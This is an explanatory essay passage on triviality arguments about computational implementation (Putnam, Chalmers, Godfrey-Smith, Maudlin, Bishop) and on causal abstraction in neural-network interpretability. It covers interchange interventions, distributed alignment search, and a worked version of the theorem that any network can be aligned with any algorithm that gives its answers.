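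But he also suspects the rule is too strict. A computer with virtual memory stores a value wherever there is free space and finds it through a pointer, so the value has no fixed region. Neural networks raise the same difficulty. Under a strict reading, the toy network with the rotated input has no variable for the first item, because no neuron encodes that item alone. Researchers who use alignment maps relax the rule by letting a variable occupy a direction in the space of activations. How far they can relax it before the collapse returns depends on which maps they allow.

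### Interfaces that do the work

In *Triviality Arguments Against Functionalism* (2009), Godfrey-Smith challenges the use of inputs and outputs to block triviality arguments. He separates a system's control system from its transducer layer, the sensors and effectors that connect the control system to the world. A pail of water cannot hold a conversation, so it fails any test that includes human inputs and outputs. But suppose the water, like an input memory, ends up in a different state for each history of disturbances. Someone could then, in principle, build an elaborate transducer layer that detects the water's exact state and produces the behaviour a person would produce. With this layer attached, the system behaves correctly, and the water's states map onto the states of the right automaton.

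Functionalists do not usually think that having a mind depends on having particular sensors and muscles. If exchanging only the transducer layer cannot create a mind, the pail had one before anyone attached the layer. Godfrey-Smith's argument doesn't require anyone to build the layer, because it concerns what the water already contributes. Nearly all the intelligence in this arrangement would lie in the layer, but a definition based only on maps and behaviour attributes it to the water.

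A functionalist could insist that inputs and outputs be of particular kinds, such as light and speech. This is hard to reconcile with Chalmers's view that a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed still implements an automaton with inputs, provided we count stimulation of the optic nerve or visual cortex as the input. Once the system's boundary can move inward like this, it is less clear what rules out a strange interface to a pail.

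The combinatorial automaton should help, since water has no separate regions that interact in the right way. Whether it does depends on how we read the conditionals. Chalmers told Godfrey-Smith in correspondence that he reads them strictly, so that any physical state that maps to a value of one component must give the right result when combined with any physical states that map to values of the others. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is too demanding. In a system that ages, a part in a state typical of youth would have to work with other parts in states typical of old age, which nobody expects. He accepts a weaker reading, on which the combinatorial automaton gives less protection against triviality.

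His objection has less force for a trained network. The weights stay fixed while researchers study it, so no part ages, and they can combine the state of one group of neurons on one input with the state of another group on a different input. Some combinations may still be unlike anything the network produces by itself, and a failure on those is hard to interpret.

Godfrey-Smith concludes that functionalists can resist triviality, but only by giving up some of the "autonomy" of functional description, the popular view that a system's functional organisation is independent of its physical details. One way to do this is to restrict which physical states can be grouped together.

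### Trivial combinatorial automata

Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that combinatorial automata with finitely many states and no inputs have trivial implementations, very similar to those Chalmers introduced combinatorial automata to avoid. Chalmers says that a combinatorial automaton can do without inputs, and uses this as a second way of describing the paralysed person. If Brown is right, the account of that person's mind needs a different basis, though the version with inputs may still avoid trivial implementations.

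Brown also doubts that a combinatorial automaton is a model of computation in the usual sense. Its rules can make a component depend in any way on the whole previous state, so it can perform any computation in a single step. Without further restrictions, it can even "compute" functions that no computer can. This objection remains even if Chalmers's definition excludes every trivial implementation. One combinatorial automaton for the pairs task has components for B1 and B2, while another has a single rule that gives the answer for each of the sixteen inputs. We can use Chalmers's definition to check whether a network implements either of them, but not to decide which is a reasonable account of an algorithm.

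Scheutz (2001), in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*, proposes a formal definition of implementation that cannot distinguish systems with the same structure from systems that are only bisimilar. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other, even if they have different numbers of states. For example, a lamp that switches between one "on" state and one "off" state is bisimilar to a lamp that cycles through four states (on, off, on, off). Knowing that a system implements a computation would therefore give less information about its causal complexity than Chalmers hoped. Scheutz thinks that computationalism survives this and that the consequences for functionalism are unclear.

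### Whether unrealised possibilities can matter

All these conditions rely on what a system would have done in other circumstances. Some philosophers reply that a mind cannot depend on events that never happen. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, supposes that a program produces a conscious experience when it runs on a certain input. He designs a machine, Olympia, that goes through the corresponding states in one fixed and very simple motion. Olympia cannot handle any other input, so he connects it to idle copies of an ordinary machine that take over if the input differs. The combined machine satisfies the strong conditionals. It no longer does if someone jams the connections, even though the copies would never have moved on the expected input.

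A defender of the computational theory must then say that the jam removes the experience even though everything that actually happens stays the same. Maudlin finds this implausible and concludes that the theory is wrong. Chalmers replies only in a footnote, saying that such conditionals are part of what it is to have a computational organisation and that Maudlin's argument needs a full treatment.

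Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) builds a similar argument on Putnam's mapping. It starts with Turing's example of a wheel that turns to the next of three positions every second unless a brake holds it. The machine's table branches because the next position depends on the brake. If we know in advance that the brake will be off for seven seconds, the branches vanish and the wheel goes through 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1. Putnam's method can then map the readings of a simple counter, such as a car's milometer, onto the same sequence. Because the mapping has to match only this one sequence, the records do not grow and the universe is large enough.

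Bishop then imagines a robot, R1, whose program has the full structure that Chalmers requires and which supposedly has experiences. R1 looks at a red square and keeps reporting its colour. Engineers delete, one by one, the branches of its program that it does not use while looking at the square, until they are left with R2, which can only run through a fixed sequence. If R1 sees bright red and R2 sees nothing, the experience must fade or stop at some point, even though each deletion removes only something the robot was not using. Bishop concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience, and therefore that if R1 has it, any open system would too.

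The argument is a variation on one of Chalmers's own. Bishop reports the objection that the comparison fails because R2, unlike R1, is no longer sensitive to its input. He answers by imagining damage to the link between R1's camera and its frame store, the memory that holds the image, so that the frame store always contains a red square. R1 will then report red whatever is in front of it. But its program and the numbers the program reads are the same as before, so its experience should be the same too.

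This answer is weaker than the gradual argument it supports. The damaged robot has lost its connection to the world, but its program would still respond differently if the numbers in the frame store changed, just as the paralysed person's visual cortex would respond to stimulation if any arrived. The deletions, by contrast, remove the responses themselves. However, the gradual argument does not need the frame store, and anyone who rejects that argument has to explain how deleting an unused branch could dim an experience.

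Maudlin and Bishop argue against the claim that computation is enough for experience. Even if they are right, R1 and R2 still differ in what they would report about a blue square, and an account of a robot's algorithm should predict that difference. For the same reason, interpretability researchers who say that a network compares two pairs need the strong conditionals to hold. Causal abstraction tests those conditionals by intervening on the network.

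## Causal abstraction as a definition of implementation

A variable can be readable from a system's states even if the system does not use it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, one might recover the word from the ripples, but that would not mean the pond represents it. Interpretability researchers often train classifiers, called probes, to predict a feature from a network's hidden states, and a probe can likewise succeed even if the network does not use the feature. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the states that encode the feature and see whether the output changes as it should.

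Causal abstraction turns this test into a definition. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects under an admissible map.

### Exact transformation

Call the network L, the low-level model, and the algorithm H, the high-level model. Run(L) is the complete list of values that L's variables take when the computation runs, and L[i] is the model that results from making the intervention i on L. An input counts as an intervention that fixes the input variables. Two maps connect the models: τ takes settings of the network's variables to settings of the algorithm's variables, and ω takes interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L under τ and ω if every intervention i that ω covers satisfies

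τ(Run(L[i])) = Run(H[ω(i)])

One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into values of the algorithm's variables. Translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm must give the same value for every variable, including the intermediate ones.

The map τ need not translate every state of the network, and ω need not translate every intervention on it. But every setting of the algorithm's variables must be the translation of some network state, and every intervention in the set the researcher has chosen for the algorithm must be the translation of some network intervention. The map ω must also preserve order, so if one intervention fixes everything another does, its translation must fix everything the other's translation does.

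Much depends on the chosen set. Suppose it contains only the sixteen inputs of the pairs task, and take any network that answers them correctly, by whatever method. Let τ read the four items from the input neurons, compute B1 and B2 from them, and copy C from the output. The equation then holds for all sixteen inputs. The map τ must also reach settings that the algorithm never enters on its own, such as B1 = 0 for a matching pair. The network has infinitely many states that no input produces, and τ can map some of them to these settings. This is very close to Chalmers's fake with an input memory and a dial, since the input neurons store the input and the unused states serve as the dial.

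### Why the early definition was too permissive

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformation in 2017 for probabilistic causal models, in which background conditions vary by chance. Beckers and Halpern (2019), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argued that the definition is too permissive, and gave an example of two completely unrelated models that are exact transformations of each other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a high-level model qualifies even though it has lost a causal relationship between two of its variables. That model still qualifies if one shuffles which low-level values stand for which high-level values, as long as the shuffled values are equally probable.

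Beckers and Halpern responded with a series of stricter definitions:

| Definition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Some τ and ω make the interventions match, given a particular probability distribution for each model |
| Uniform transformation | The same τ and ω work for every low-level distribution, each paired with some high-level one |
| τ-abstraction | The map τ determines which interventions correspond |
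| Strong τ-abstraction | In addition, the high-level model allows all interventions on its variables |

Uniform transformation prevents anyone from hiding a difference between two models by choosing a convenient distribution, and it rejects the pair of unrelated models. The next step removes the freedom to choose τ and ω separately. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) calls exact transformation "arguably too flexible" and explains that τ alone determines both ω and the correspondence between background conditions. The last step rules out the trick in the pairs example by no longer letting a researcher leave out interventions on B1 and B2. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats this last condition as the ordinary case of causal abstraction.

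The networks that interpretability researchers study are usually deterministic given their input, so the problem with distributions matters less for them. The other two problems still apply, but constructive abstraction avoids both.

### Constructive abstraction and the hand-built network

In a constructive abstraction, each variable X of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, Π_X, and a map π_X from that group's activations to the values of X. The groups must not overlap, though some neurons may belong to none. The maps π_X together determine τ and ω, and ω applies to interventions that fix whole groups. H is a constructive abstraction of L if it is an exact transformation of L under this τ and ω, with all interventions on H's variables allowed.

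The hand-built network of Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrates this. Its first layer computes h1 to h4, as given earlier. A second layer and the output Y then compute:

- g1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
- g2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
- g3 = h1 + h2
- g4 = h3 + h4
- Y = max(0, g1 + g2 − 0.99 × g3 − 0.99 × g4)

Under the decoding map from before, B1 corresponds to the group h1 and h2, and B2 to h3 and h4. C is 1 when Y is zero. The second layer belongs to no variable. Three inputs give:

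| Items | h1 to h4 | g1 to g4 | Y | B1, B2, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 |

In the second row, the sum inside the last max is −1.98, which the max turns into 0. If the last two weights were +0.99, Y would be 1.98 and the network would answer no when both pairs differ. The network needs g3 and g4 only when items can take values other than 0 and 1, because two mismatched pairs may then differ by unequal amounts, and g1 + g2 alone would be positive.

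One intervention fixes B1 at 1 on the items 0, 1, 0, 1, as if the first pair matched. In the algorithm, B2 stays 0, so the answer changes from 1 to 0. The corresponding intervention in the network sets h1 and h2 to 0, their values on 0, 0, 1, 1. The first layer becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), Y becomes 0.01 and the answer is also 0. Each pair of neurons takes only three settings on actual inputs, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each pair can be left alone or fixed at one of these settings, so the sixteen inputs give 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 runs, and the network matches the algorithm on all of them.

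Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues break every constructive abstraction into three operations. Here, the first drops the second layer and connects its neighbours directly. The second merges h1 and h2 into a single variable with three values, and does the same for h3 and h4. The third merges the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "different", which leaves the pairs algorithm.

Without the restriction to settings that occur on actual inputs, the network would not implement the algorithm it was built to implement. Suppose someone sets h1 and h2 both to 1, which no input does. The neurons are equal, so the check would give B1 = 1, "same". But the later layers use their sum, and a sum of 2 has the effect of a mismatch. This is why the maps may be partial, and Geiger, Harding and Icard say that constructive abstraction concerns interventions constrained by what happens on the model's inputs.

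### Translation and the rival circuit

Since trained networks seldom store variables in separate neurons, Geiger, Harding and Icard allow a translation before the grouping. A translation is a bijection, which pairs each setting of the old variables with exactly one setting of the new ones, so no information is lost. If F applies all of L's rules once to a setting, the rules of the translated model τ(L) are

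F*(v) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v)))

One converts the new variables back into the old ones, applies the old rules, and converts the result into the new variables. Every translation is an exact transformation. But the corresponding interventions can be complicated, because fixing one new variable may require replacing the rules for several old ones.

The rival circuit from the first section shows how complicated they can get. Write same(x, y) for 1 if x and y are equal and 0 if they are not, and differ(x, y) for the opposite. The circuit computes D1 = same(A1, A2), works out the final answer D2 from all four items in one step, and sets C to D2. The translation keeps the items and C, sets B1 = D1, and sets B2 = same(D1, D2):

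| D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map is a bijection because each row on the left has its own row on the right. It also gives the right values. When the answer is yes, the second pair must match if the first matches and differ if the first differs. In the translated circuit, B2 depends only on the last two items and C equals same(B1, B2), so the circuit is exactly the pairs algorithm.

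Now fix B1 at 0 for the items 0, 0, 1, 1. In the algorithm, B2 remains 1 and the answer becomes 0. Setting D1 to 0 in the circuit does not reproduce this, because D2 does not depend on D1 and the answer stays 1. Under the translation, that change alters B1 and B2 together. To alter B1 alone, one has to keep B2 equal to same(A3, A4). With D1 at 0, same(D1, D2) is the opposite of D2, so D2 must follow the rule differ(A3, A4). On these items D2 is then 0, the answer is 0, and B2 decodes to same(0, 0) = 1, as in the algorithm. The other interventions follow in the same way:

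| In the algorithm | D1 in the circuit | D2 in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Fix B1 at 0 | 0 | differ(A3, A4) |
| Fix B1 at 1 | 1 | same(A3, A4) |
| Fix B2 at 0 | unchanged | differ(A1, A2) |
| Fix B2 at 1 | unchanged | same(A1, A2) |

(Geiger, Harding and Icard's example lists the second row's replacements for B1 = 0, but they are the ones for B1 = 1.) Changing the variable for the first pair requires adding a comparison of the second pair that the circuit never had.

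Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues require such operations to form an intervention algebra, which means that they combine as ordinary interventions do. Interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable overrides the first. An operation that flips a variable's rule fails this condition, because doing it twice restores the original rule. The replacements in the table meet the condition if they take account of interventions already made. For example, fixing both B1 and B2 at 0 sets D1 to 0 and D2 to a constant 1, whichever is fixed first.

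Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition of implementation combines the two steps. Let C be a class of admissible translations. H is an abstraction under translation of L, relative to C, if C contains some τ such that H is a constructive abstraction of τ(L). A system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction under translation of the system, relative to a suitable C. The rival circuit implements the pairs algorithm if C contains every bijection, but not if C contains only the identity. The relabelling above is also excluded if C contains only linear maps, since no weighted sum of D1 and D2 with a cut-off gives B2. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask whether anyone would want to say that this circuit implements the pairs algorithm, and under their definition the answer depends on C.

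### Interchange interventions, IIA and distributed alignment search

A researcher who suspects that a trained network implements some algorithm has to find the groups and the maps. The task supplies only the maps for inputs and outputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues construct the other maps from the algorithm. For each input, they record a group's activations and label them with the value that the algorithm's variable has on that input. The labelling fails if two inputs produce the same activations but different values. In the hand-built network, for example, h1 alone cannot stand for B1, because h1 is 0 whether the first pair is 0, 0 or 0, 1.

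So far this is Putnam's method of labelling each state with whatever the automaton is supposed to be doing. Interventions are needed to show that the labels are wrong. An interchange intervention works as follows:

1. Run the network on a source input and save the activations of the group that stands for some variable.
2. Start a run on another input, the base, and replace the group's activations with the saved ones.
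3. Let the run continue and record the output.
4. Do the same in the algorithm, giving the variable the value that it has on the source input, and compare the outputs.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these experiments in which the outputs agree. With n inputs and k source inputs in each experiment, there are n^(k+1) combinations, and

IIA = (number of combinations with matching outputs) / n^(k+1)

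The pairs task with binary items has 16³ = 4,096 combinations of base and source inputs when B1 and B2 each have a separate source. IIA compares only outputs, so it is a weaker test than exact transformation, which compares every variable. A device that always outputs zero would score 100% under any alignment with an algorithm that always outputs zero.

If a variable doesn't have its own group of neurons, the swap has to be done in other coordinates. The toy network whose weights rotate the input by 20 degrees should output yes when both of its items are 1, and it does this by checking whether h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. The base input (0, 1) has hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) has hidden state (0.60, 1.28). Changing the first item of the base to 1 should change the output to yes. But copying h1 from the source gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs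 no. Rotating both hidden states back by 20 degrees gives (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate from the source now gives (1, 1), which rotates forward to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88, so the network outputs yes. Geiger, Wu and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention.

For a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduced, learns it:

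1. Train the network on its task and then freeze its weights.
2. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and the number of rotated coordinates to assign to each variable.
3. Make a set of examples, each with a base input, one or more sources, and the output that the algorithm gives after the swap.
4. For each example, rotate the hidden states with a matrix R, swap the assigned coordinates, rotate back and let the network finish.
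5. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the network's outputs move towards the algorithm's.
6. Measure IIA with the final R.

DAS changes only the rotation R, so the network itself learns nothing. But DAS does search for a rotation under which interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the chosen algorithm.

On the pairs task, with random vectors as items, DAS found what looks like the two-variable algorithm. In the first layer of a 16-neuron network, the best rotation for both variables reached an IIA of 1.00. Searching through groups of neurons without a rotation reached at most 0.60, where chance is about 0.50. DAS reached at most 0.57 in the second layer and only chance in the third, perhaps because the network had by then combined the two comparisons. An algorithm that tracks only whether the first pair matches scored up to 0.99 in a 32-neuron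 network. This is consistent with the two-variable result, since dropping B2 from the pairs algorithm produces that algorithm. An algorithm whose only variable is the identity of the first item stayed near chance in the first layer. The scores are the best of three runs, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues measured them on the examples they had used to fit the rotation, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

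Their second experiment shows that a perfect score can mislead. They trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word. Using DAS, they found a part of the ninth layer that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 1.00. They then applied a second rotation to that part and found that it split almost perfectly into a representation of each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so what had looked like the relation between the words was a pair of word identities. The same check on the pairs network gave an IIA of 0.51, so that network does seem to encode sameness separately from the items.

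### Which of Chalmers's demands the definition meets

Causal abstraction includes most of the requirements that Chalmers added to the simple mapping account, and his combinatorial automata fit the framework with each component of the state as a variable. His strong conditionals become the requirement that interventions on the system and on the algorithm have matching effects, even when they produce states that no input would. The maps for inputs and outputs are fixed. The machine that counts 1s and keeps a list of its inputs no longer qualifies as an implementation when its list is relabelled as B1 and B2, at least if each variable needs its own group of parts. This is because altering the list does not change the machine's answer, whereas altering B2 changes the algorithm's.

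The conditionals are weaker than they could be, because a partial map can satisfy even Chalmers's strict reading of them by omitting states that don't fit. The hand-built network's map, for example, has to omit h1 = h2 = 1. A map cannot omit arbitrary states, since ω must cover every interchange intervention, but researchers still learn nothing about states far from those that inputs produce.

Constructive abstraction still requires separate regions, so its groups of neurons cannot overlap. Translation drops this requirement, and in the rival circuit no single part stands for B2. It uses the intervention algebra instead of regions, so the new variables need not occupy separate places as long as one can change each without disturbing the others.

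If the class C contains every bijection, it allows arbitrary maps from the whole system's state, and Chalmers argued that such maps make the requirement of several components worthless. But the definition also requires the translated variables to respond correctly to interventions, which is more than he assumed in that argument. Sutter and colleagues settled mathematically, for a broad class of neural networks, whether this extra requirement excludes any algorithm that gives the network's answers.

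## The proof that any network can be aligned with any algorithm for its task

If researchers allow every bijection, requiring variables to respond correctly to interventions does not rule out any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network. Sutter and colleagues proved this for networks that meet five conditions, in Theorem 1 of their 2025 paper. The proof amounts to filling in a very large table, and a version with four inputs is small enough to write out.

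The theorem concerns alignment maps, which relabel the hidden states of each layer separately and keep the number of coordinates the same. Some of the new coordinates stand for the algorithm's variables. The theorem puts no other limit on the relabelling, so the map may send two nearly identical hidden states to opposite ends of the space, and it need not follow any formula.

The theorem states that, for any algorithm and any network that meet the conditions, some alignment map makes the algorithm an "input-restricted distributed abstraction" of the network. "Distributed" means that the relabelling comes before the grouping. "Input-restricted" means that interventions can only set a variable to a value it takes on some real input, possibly after earlier interventions of the same kind. These are called interchange interventions, and Geiger, Harding and Icard call them recursive when they are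 nested in this way. Every such intervention must have the same effect on the network as on the algorithm. The inputs may not be relabelled, and the network's answer is its most probable output.

### The five assumptions

1. The inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
2. No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer. Mathematicians call a function with this property injective.
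3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer a higher probability than any other.
4. The algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in a later layer than the variables it depends on, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network already solves the task, so it gives the same answer as the algorithm on every input.

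For the pairs algorithm, the fourth assumption requires the network to have one hidden layer with at least three neurons, one for B1, one for B2 and a spare. For an algorithm with a chain of ten intermediate variables, each depending on the one before, it requires at least ten hidden layers.

### Four inputs and one variable

Suppose the pairs task has only four inputs, and a network solves it by counting the 1s and answering yes if the count is even. Its last hidden layer has two neurons. The first, h1, holds the answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The second, h2, holds the input's number in the list below. The network answers yes if h1 is above 0.5 and does not use h2.

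The algorithm has one intermediate variable, B1, which records whether the first pair matches. The last step computes the answer from B1 and the second pair.

| Input | Items | h1, h2 | B1 | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | same | yes |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 1 | different | no |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 3 | 0 | same | no |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 4 | 0 | different | yes |

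The network does not seem to implement this algorithm. The only trace of B1 in the layer is in h2, which has no effect on the answer. A linear map cannot produce an alignment either, because the new h1 after a swap is the sum of a number that depends on the source input and a number that depends on the base input. No cut-off on such a sum gives the right answer for every swap.

An arbitrary relabelling can align the network with the algorithm by mapping the hidden state for input n to (n, n). Then (1, 1) stays (1, 1), (0, 2) becomes (2, 2), (0, 3) becomes (3, 3) and (1, 4) becomes (4, 4). The first new coordinate stands for B1, with 1 and 2 meaning "same" and 3 and 4 meaning "different". The second is spare and identifies the base input.

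Now take B1 from input 3 and put it into a run on input 1. The new coordinates are (3, 1), a combination that no input produces. The algorithm has a definite answer for this case: B1 is 0, the second pair matches, and so the answer is no. The relabelling has not yet paired (3, 1) with any hidden state, so the map-maker is free to choose one. Any hidden state with h1 = 0 makes the network answer no, and (0, 13) will do. The other combinations work in the same way:

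| Base input | B1 from input 1 | B1 from input 2 | B1 from input 3 | B1 from input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) yes | (1, 12) yes | (0, 13) no | (0, 14) no |
| 2 | (0, 21) no | (0, 2) no | (1, 23) yes | (1, 24) yes |
| 3 | (1, 31) yes | (1, 32) yes | (0, 3) no | (0, 34) no |
| 4 | (0, 41) no | (0, 42) no | (1, 43) yes | (1, 4) yes |

The four entries on the diagonal are the hidden states that the inputs produce. Whoever built the map chose the other twelve. All sixteen are different, so the relabelling is invertible on them. The network gives the algorithm's answer after every swap, so the IIA is 100%.

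The same method works whatever B1 means. If the algorithm recorded whether the second pair matches, or how many 1s there are, the map-maker would write different entries.

### The general proof

With infinitely many inputs nobody can write the table down, and with variables in several layers a swap in one layer changes what the next layer receives. The proof therefore goes through the network one layer at a time and makes sure that three things remain true:

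- Each variable that belongs to the layer has its own coordinate, and that coordinate determines its value.
- If the network continues from this layer, after any swaps so far, it gives the algorithm's answer.
- The spare coordinates determine the values of all variables from earlier layers.

At the input layer, all three hold because the network solves the task and nobody has swapped anything yet. A layer without variables keeps its original coordinates. A layer with variables takes five steps:

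1. List every hidden state that can arrive at the layer, from any input and after any swaps in earlier layers. The list is countable, because the inputs are countable and each swap draws on finitely many of them.
2. Give each state on the list its own real number on every coordinate, just as the example gave each state its number twice. There are always enough numbers, because the real numbers are uncountable: no list contains them all. Each coordinate now identifies the state by itself, and since different inputs have different states, it also determines the value of every variable.
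3. List the new combinations that swaps in this layer can create. This list is countable too. In each combination, the variables' own coordinates give their values and the spare coordinates give everything earlier, so together they determine the algorithm's answer.
4. Find hidden states that produce this answer. By the third assumption, at least one exists. Small changes to it barely change the output probabilities, because the network is continuous. If the winning answer leads the runner-up by a margin m, it still wins whenever the output moves by less than m/2. A whole ball of hidden states around the first one therefore gives the same answer, and a ball contains uncountably many points.
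5. Give each new combination its own hidden state from the right ball, and avoid the states listed in step 1. A countable list cannot use up an uncountable supply.

The relabelling so far covers only a countable set of hidden states. Sutter and colleagues extend it to the whole space, mostly by leaving the remaining points where they are, and then move on to the next layer.

### What the theorem covers

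The abstract of the paper announces that "any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm", but the theorem covers only algorithms that agree with the network on every input. A later paper makes the reason easy to see. For a single variable, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, write the requirement as one equation:

network's output after the swap = f(base input, value of the variable on the source input)

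Here f is the algorithm's last step. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the equation requires the network's ordinary output to equal the algorithm's. A network that outputs "no" for 0, 0, 0, 0 therefore cannot align perfectly with any algorithm that outputs "yes" on that input. For a language model that makes mistakes, the theorem applies to algorithms that make the same mistakes, or to the inputs that the model gets right.

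Because of the limit on interventions, the map in the example guarantees the right answer only for the sixteen combinations in the table, and not for a first coordinate of 2.5, which no input produces. Researchers who use DAS accept the same limit, so the theorem still applies to their claims. Theorem 1 does not apply to stronger definitions of causal abstraction, such as those that allow every intervention on the algorithm's variables.

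The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. It gives no way to find the map from a sample of inputs, and no assurance that a map fitted to some inputs works on others. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting, because building the map requires knowing every hidden state and how the rest of the network responds to it. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,255 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads), so there are more than 16 billion two-token prompts, and the map has to cover all of them.

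### Testing the assumptions

Text meets the first assumption, because it consists of finite strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary. Images at a fixed resolution also meet it. The version of the pairs task that researchers usually train networks on does not meet it in theory, because its items are vectors of real numbers. In practice, a computer stores these numbers with finite precision, so there are only finitely many possible inputs.

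However, finite precision conflicts with other parts of the proof. The proof requires uncountably many hidden states, but a real layer has only finitely many. It also requires each coordinate to have a different value in every possible state. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, too few to distinguish even the one-token prompts of Llama-3.1-8B.

A more economical map avoids most of this problem. In the example, the first coordinate could be B1 itself, 1 or 0, while the second keeps the input's number. Swaps then create only four new combinations instead of twelve, because exchanging one "same" for another changes nothing. The map can also spread the spare information over many coordinates. For a finite set of inputs and a wide layer, the conclusion probably still holds at finite precision, although the proof as written does not.

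The assumption that no two inputs share a hidden state looks doubtful at first, because many components of a network discard information. The hand-built network from earlier violates it, and no alignment map can recover the number of 1s from its first layer. IIA alone would miss this, because swapping the whole layer makes the network give the source input's answer, as a counting algorithm predicts. The full definition also requires the inserted activations to determine the variable's value, as *Parasite Features* points out, and here they do not.

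The assumption has strong support for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different hidden states, when a layer's activations at all positions are taken together. Their proof covers only untrained networks. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to trained models and to the hidden state at the last token alone.

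The argument treats the distance between two prompts' hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which random weights avoid with probability one. For any two prompts, one can construct a setting of the weights that gives them different hidden states, so the function is not zero everywhere. Gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1 also cannot move the weights into that measure-zero set in any finite number of steps.

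Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly, comparing the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several language models. They found none. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found none. Nor did they find any in models with weights rounded to lower precision. These tests cover a tiny share of possible prompts, but the results are consistent with the theorem.

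The proof by Sutter and colleagues needs slightly more than injectivity on inputs. A swap puts the network into a state that no input produces. If the algorithm has variables in later layers, these artificial states must also remain distinct as they pass through the network, which injectivity on inputs does not guarantee. Nikolaou and colleagues note that individual transformer components are not injective on the whole space. The map-maker can often avoid the problem by choosing states that do not merge later, since there are uncountably many to choose from. This fails only if a layer merges an entire region that the map needs. The problem does not arise for an algorithm whose intermediate variables all fit in one layer, like the pairs algorithm.

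The third assumption can fail in language models because of the softmax bottleneck. A model computes a score for every token from a final hidden state that usually has far fewer coordinates than the vocabulary has tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. As a result, there may be tokens that no hidden state can make the most probable. For example, if the final state is a single number h and three tokens have the scores h, −h and 0, the third token ties with the others when h is 0 but never scores higher than both.

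Sutter and colleagues accept that their assumption may fail for this reason, and cite Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), who found that such tokens are possible in theory but rare in practice. An unreachable token matters only if the algorithm has to output it after some swap. Nikolaou and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Jiang and Haghtalab that the building blocks of modern architectures are almost always surjective, meaning they can produce any vector of the right size. If every layer is surjective, any answer reachable from the last layer is also reachable from the earlier ones.

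### Comparison with Putnam's theorem

Both proofs rely on states that never repeat and on freedom to group them, but they use these to prove different things.

| | Putnam's theorem | Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|
| What never repeats | The total state of a system over time | The hidden state across inputs |
| Permitted maps | Any grouping of total states | Any bijection on each layer, and any grouping of a coordinate's values |
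| What has to match | One actual run | Every input and every swap built from real inputs |
| Inputs and outputs | None | The network's own, with no relabelling |
| Computations covered | Every finite automaton without inputs | Every algorithm with the network's answers whose steps fit its layers |
| Systems covered | Every ordinary open system | Networks that meet the five assumptions |

Putnam supports his premise that an open system never returns to the same total state with an argument about signals from natural clocks. A mathematical proof and billions of comparisons support the corresponding premise for language models.

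The rule for alignment maps is a little stricter than Putnam's, since a map must be invertible, work within one layer, and be the same for all inputs. These restrictions exclude very little, because the map can still be gerrymandered. In the example, the map groups the coordinate values 1 and 2 only because the algorithm sets B1 to 1 on the two inputs that produce them.

The theorem's main advance over Putnam's argument is that the alignment map has to give the right result for every input and for every combination of values that swaps can create, so Chalmers's objection that Putnam matched only one run does not apply. However, the theorem covers far fewer systems. It does not apply to rocks, and it does not imply that a network implements algorithms for tasks other than its own.

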